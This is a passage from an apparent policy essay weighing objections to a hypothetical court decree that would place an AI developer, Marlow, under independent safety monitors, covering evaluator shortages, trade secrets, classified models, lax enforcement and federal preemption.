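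Annual revision may still be too slow. Reed and colleagues argue that supervision after the event becomes ineffective when AI systems act autonomously, and that regulation must become more active. A decree can partly address this if its duties cover the test network and any agent running on it, whatever the model is called. It would work less well if Marlow's next models caused harm unrelated to testing.

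### Objections to such an order

Experts have no agreed test for whether a frontier model is safe. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has pointed out that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare, EconoTimes reported. Standards for evaluators' own working conditions are starting to appear, and Transluce will use one to document its conditions at OpenAI. The lack of an agreed test and consistent methods is a strong objection to an order that forbids Marlow to release "unsafe" models. It matters much less to a rule about internet connections or reporting deadlines, although Marlow could obey every term of this decree and still release a dangerous model.

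The shortage of qualified monitors is harder to fix. METR lists 27 technical staff on its website, and it already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. A team of six at one company would equal more than a fifth of that staff. Large accounting firms have more people, but the assessments of Google and Facebook suggest that these firms shouldn't be used without technical specialists. Steady public funding might help. METR already earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office, so a government can pay such a group without the developer choosing it. For the next few years, though, courts could probably supervise only a handful of developers in this way.

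Marlow's rivals would gain while it was paused, and some of them might be running equally careless tests. That disadvantage is part of the deterrent, since the rivals would know the same could happen to them. It is also unfair if Marlow is under an order only because its victim happened to notice. Checking the rivals too would reduce the unfairness, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* suggests that this is practical. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily took part in that pilot and gave METR access to their most capable internal models. But a court could not make Marlow's rivals take part in such checks without a case against them.

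Marlow could weaken the order by calling embarrassing facts trade secrets, and the federal government could weaken it by calling them national security information. A judge can handle trade secrets by reading the full report under seal and releasing a summary. Classified information is harder to handle, because a monitor would need a security clearance that only the federal government can grant. If the government refused, Ohio's monitor might be unable to examine the models Marlow supplied to the military or the intelligence agencies.

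A later government might also lose interest in the order. The FTC cancelled its order against Rytr without asking a judge. Ending Marlow's decree early would require a judge's approval, but a new Ohio attorney general could leave the decree in place and never enforce it. To guard against this, several states could sign as parties, so that any of them could act on a breach. The monitor could also report directly to the judge, which would meet one of Judge O'Connor's objections to Boeing's plea deal.

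Congress could still put the decree at risk. If a new federal law overrode the state laws on which Ohio had sued, Marlow could ask the judge to change or end the decree. It would have a good argument under *Rufo* because the law would have changed significantly.
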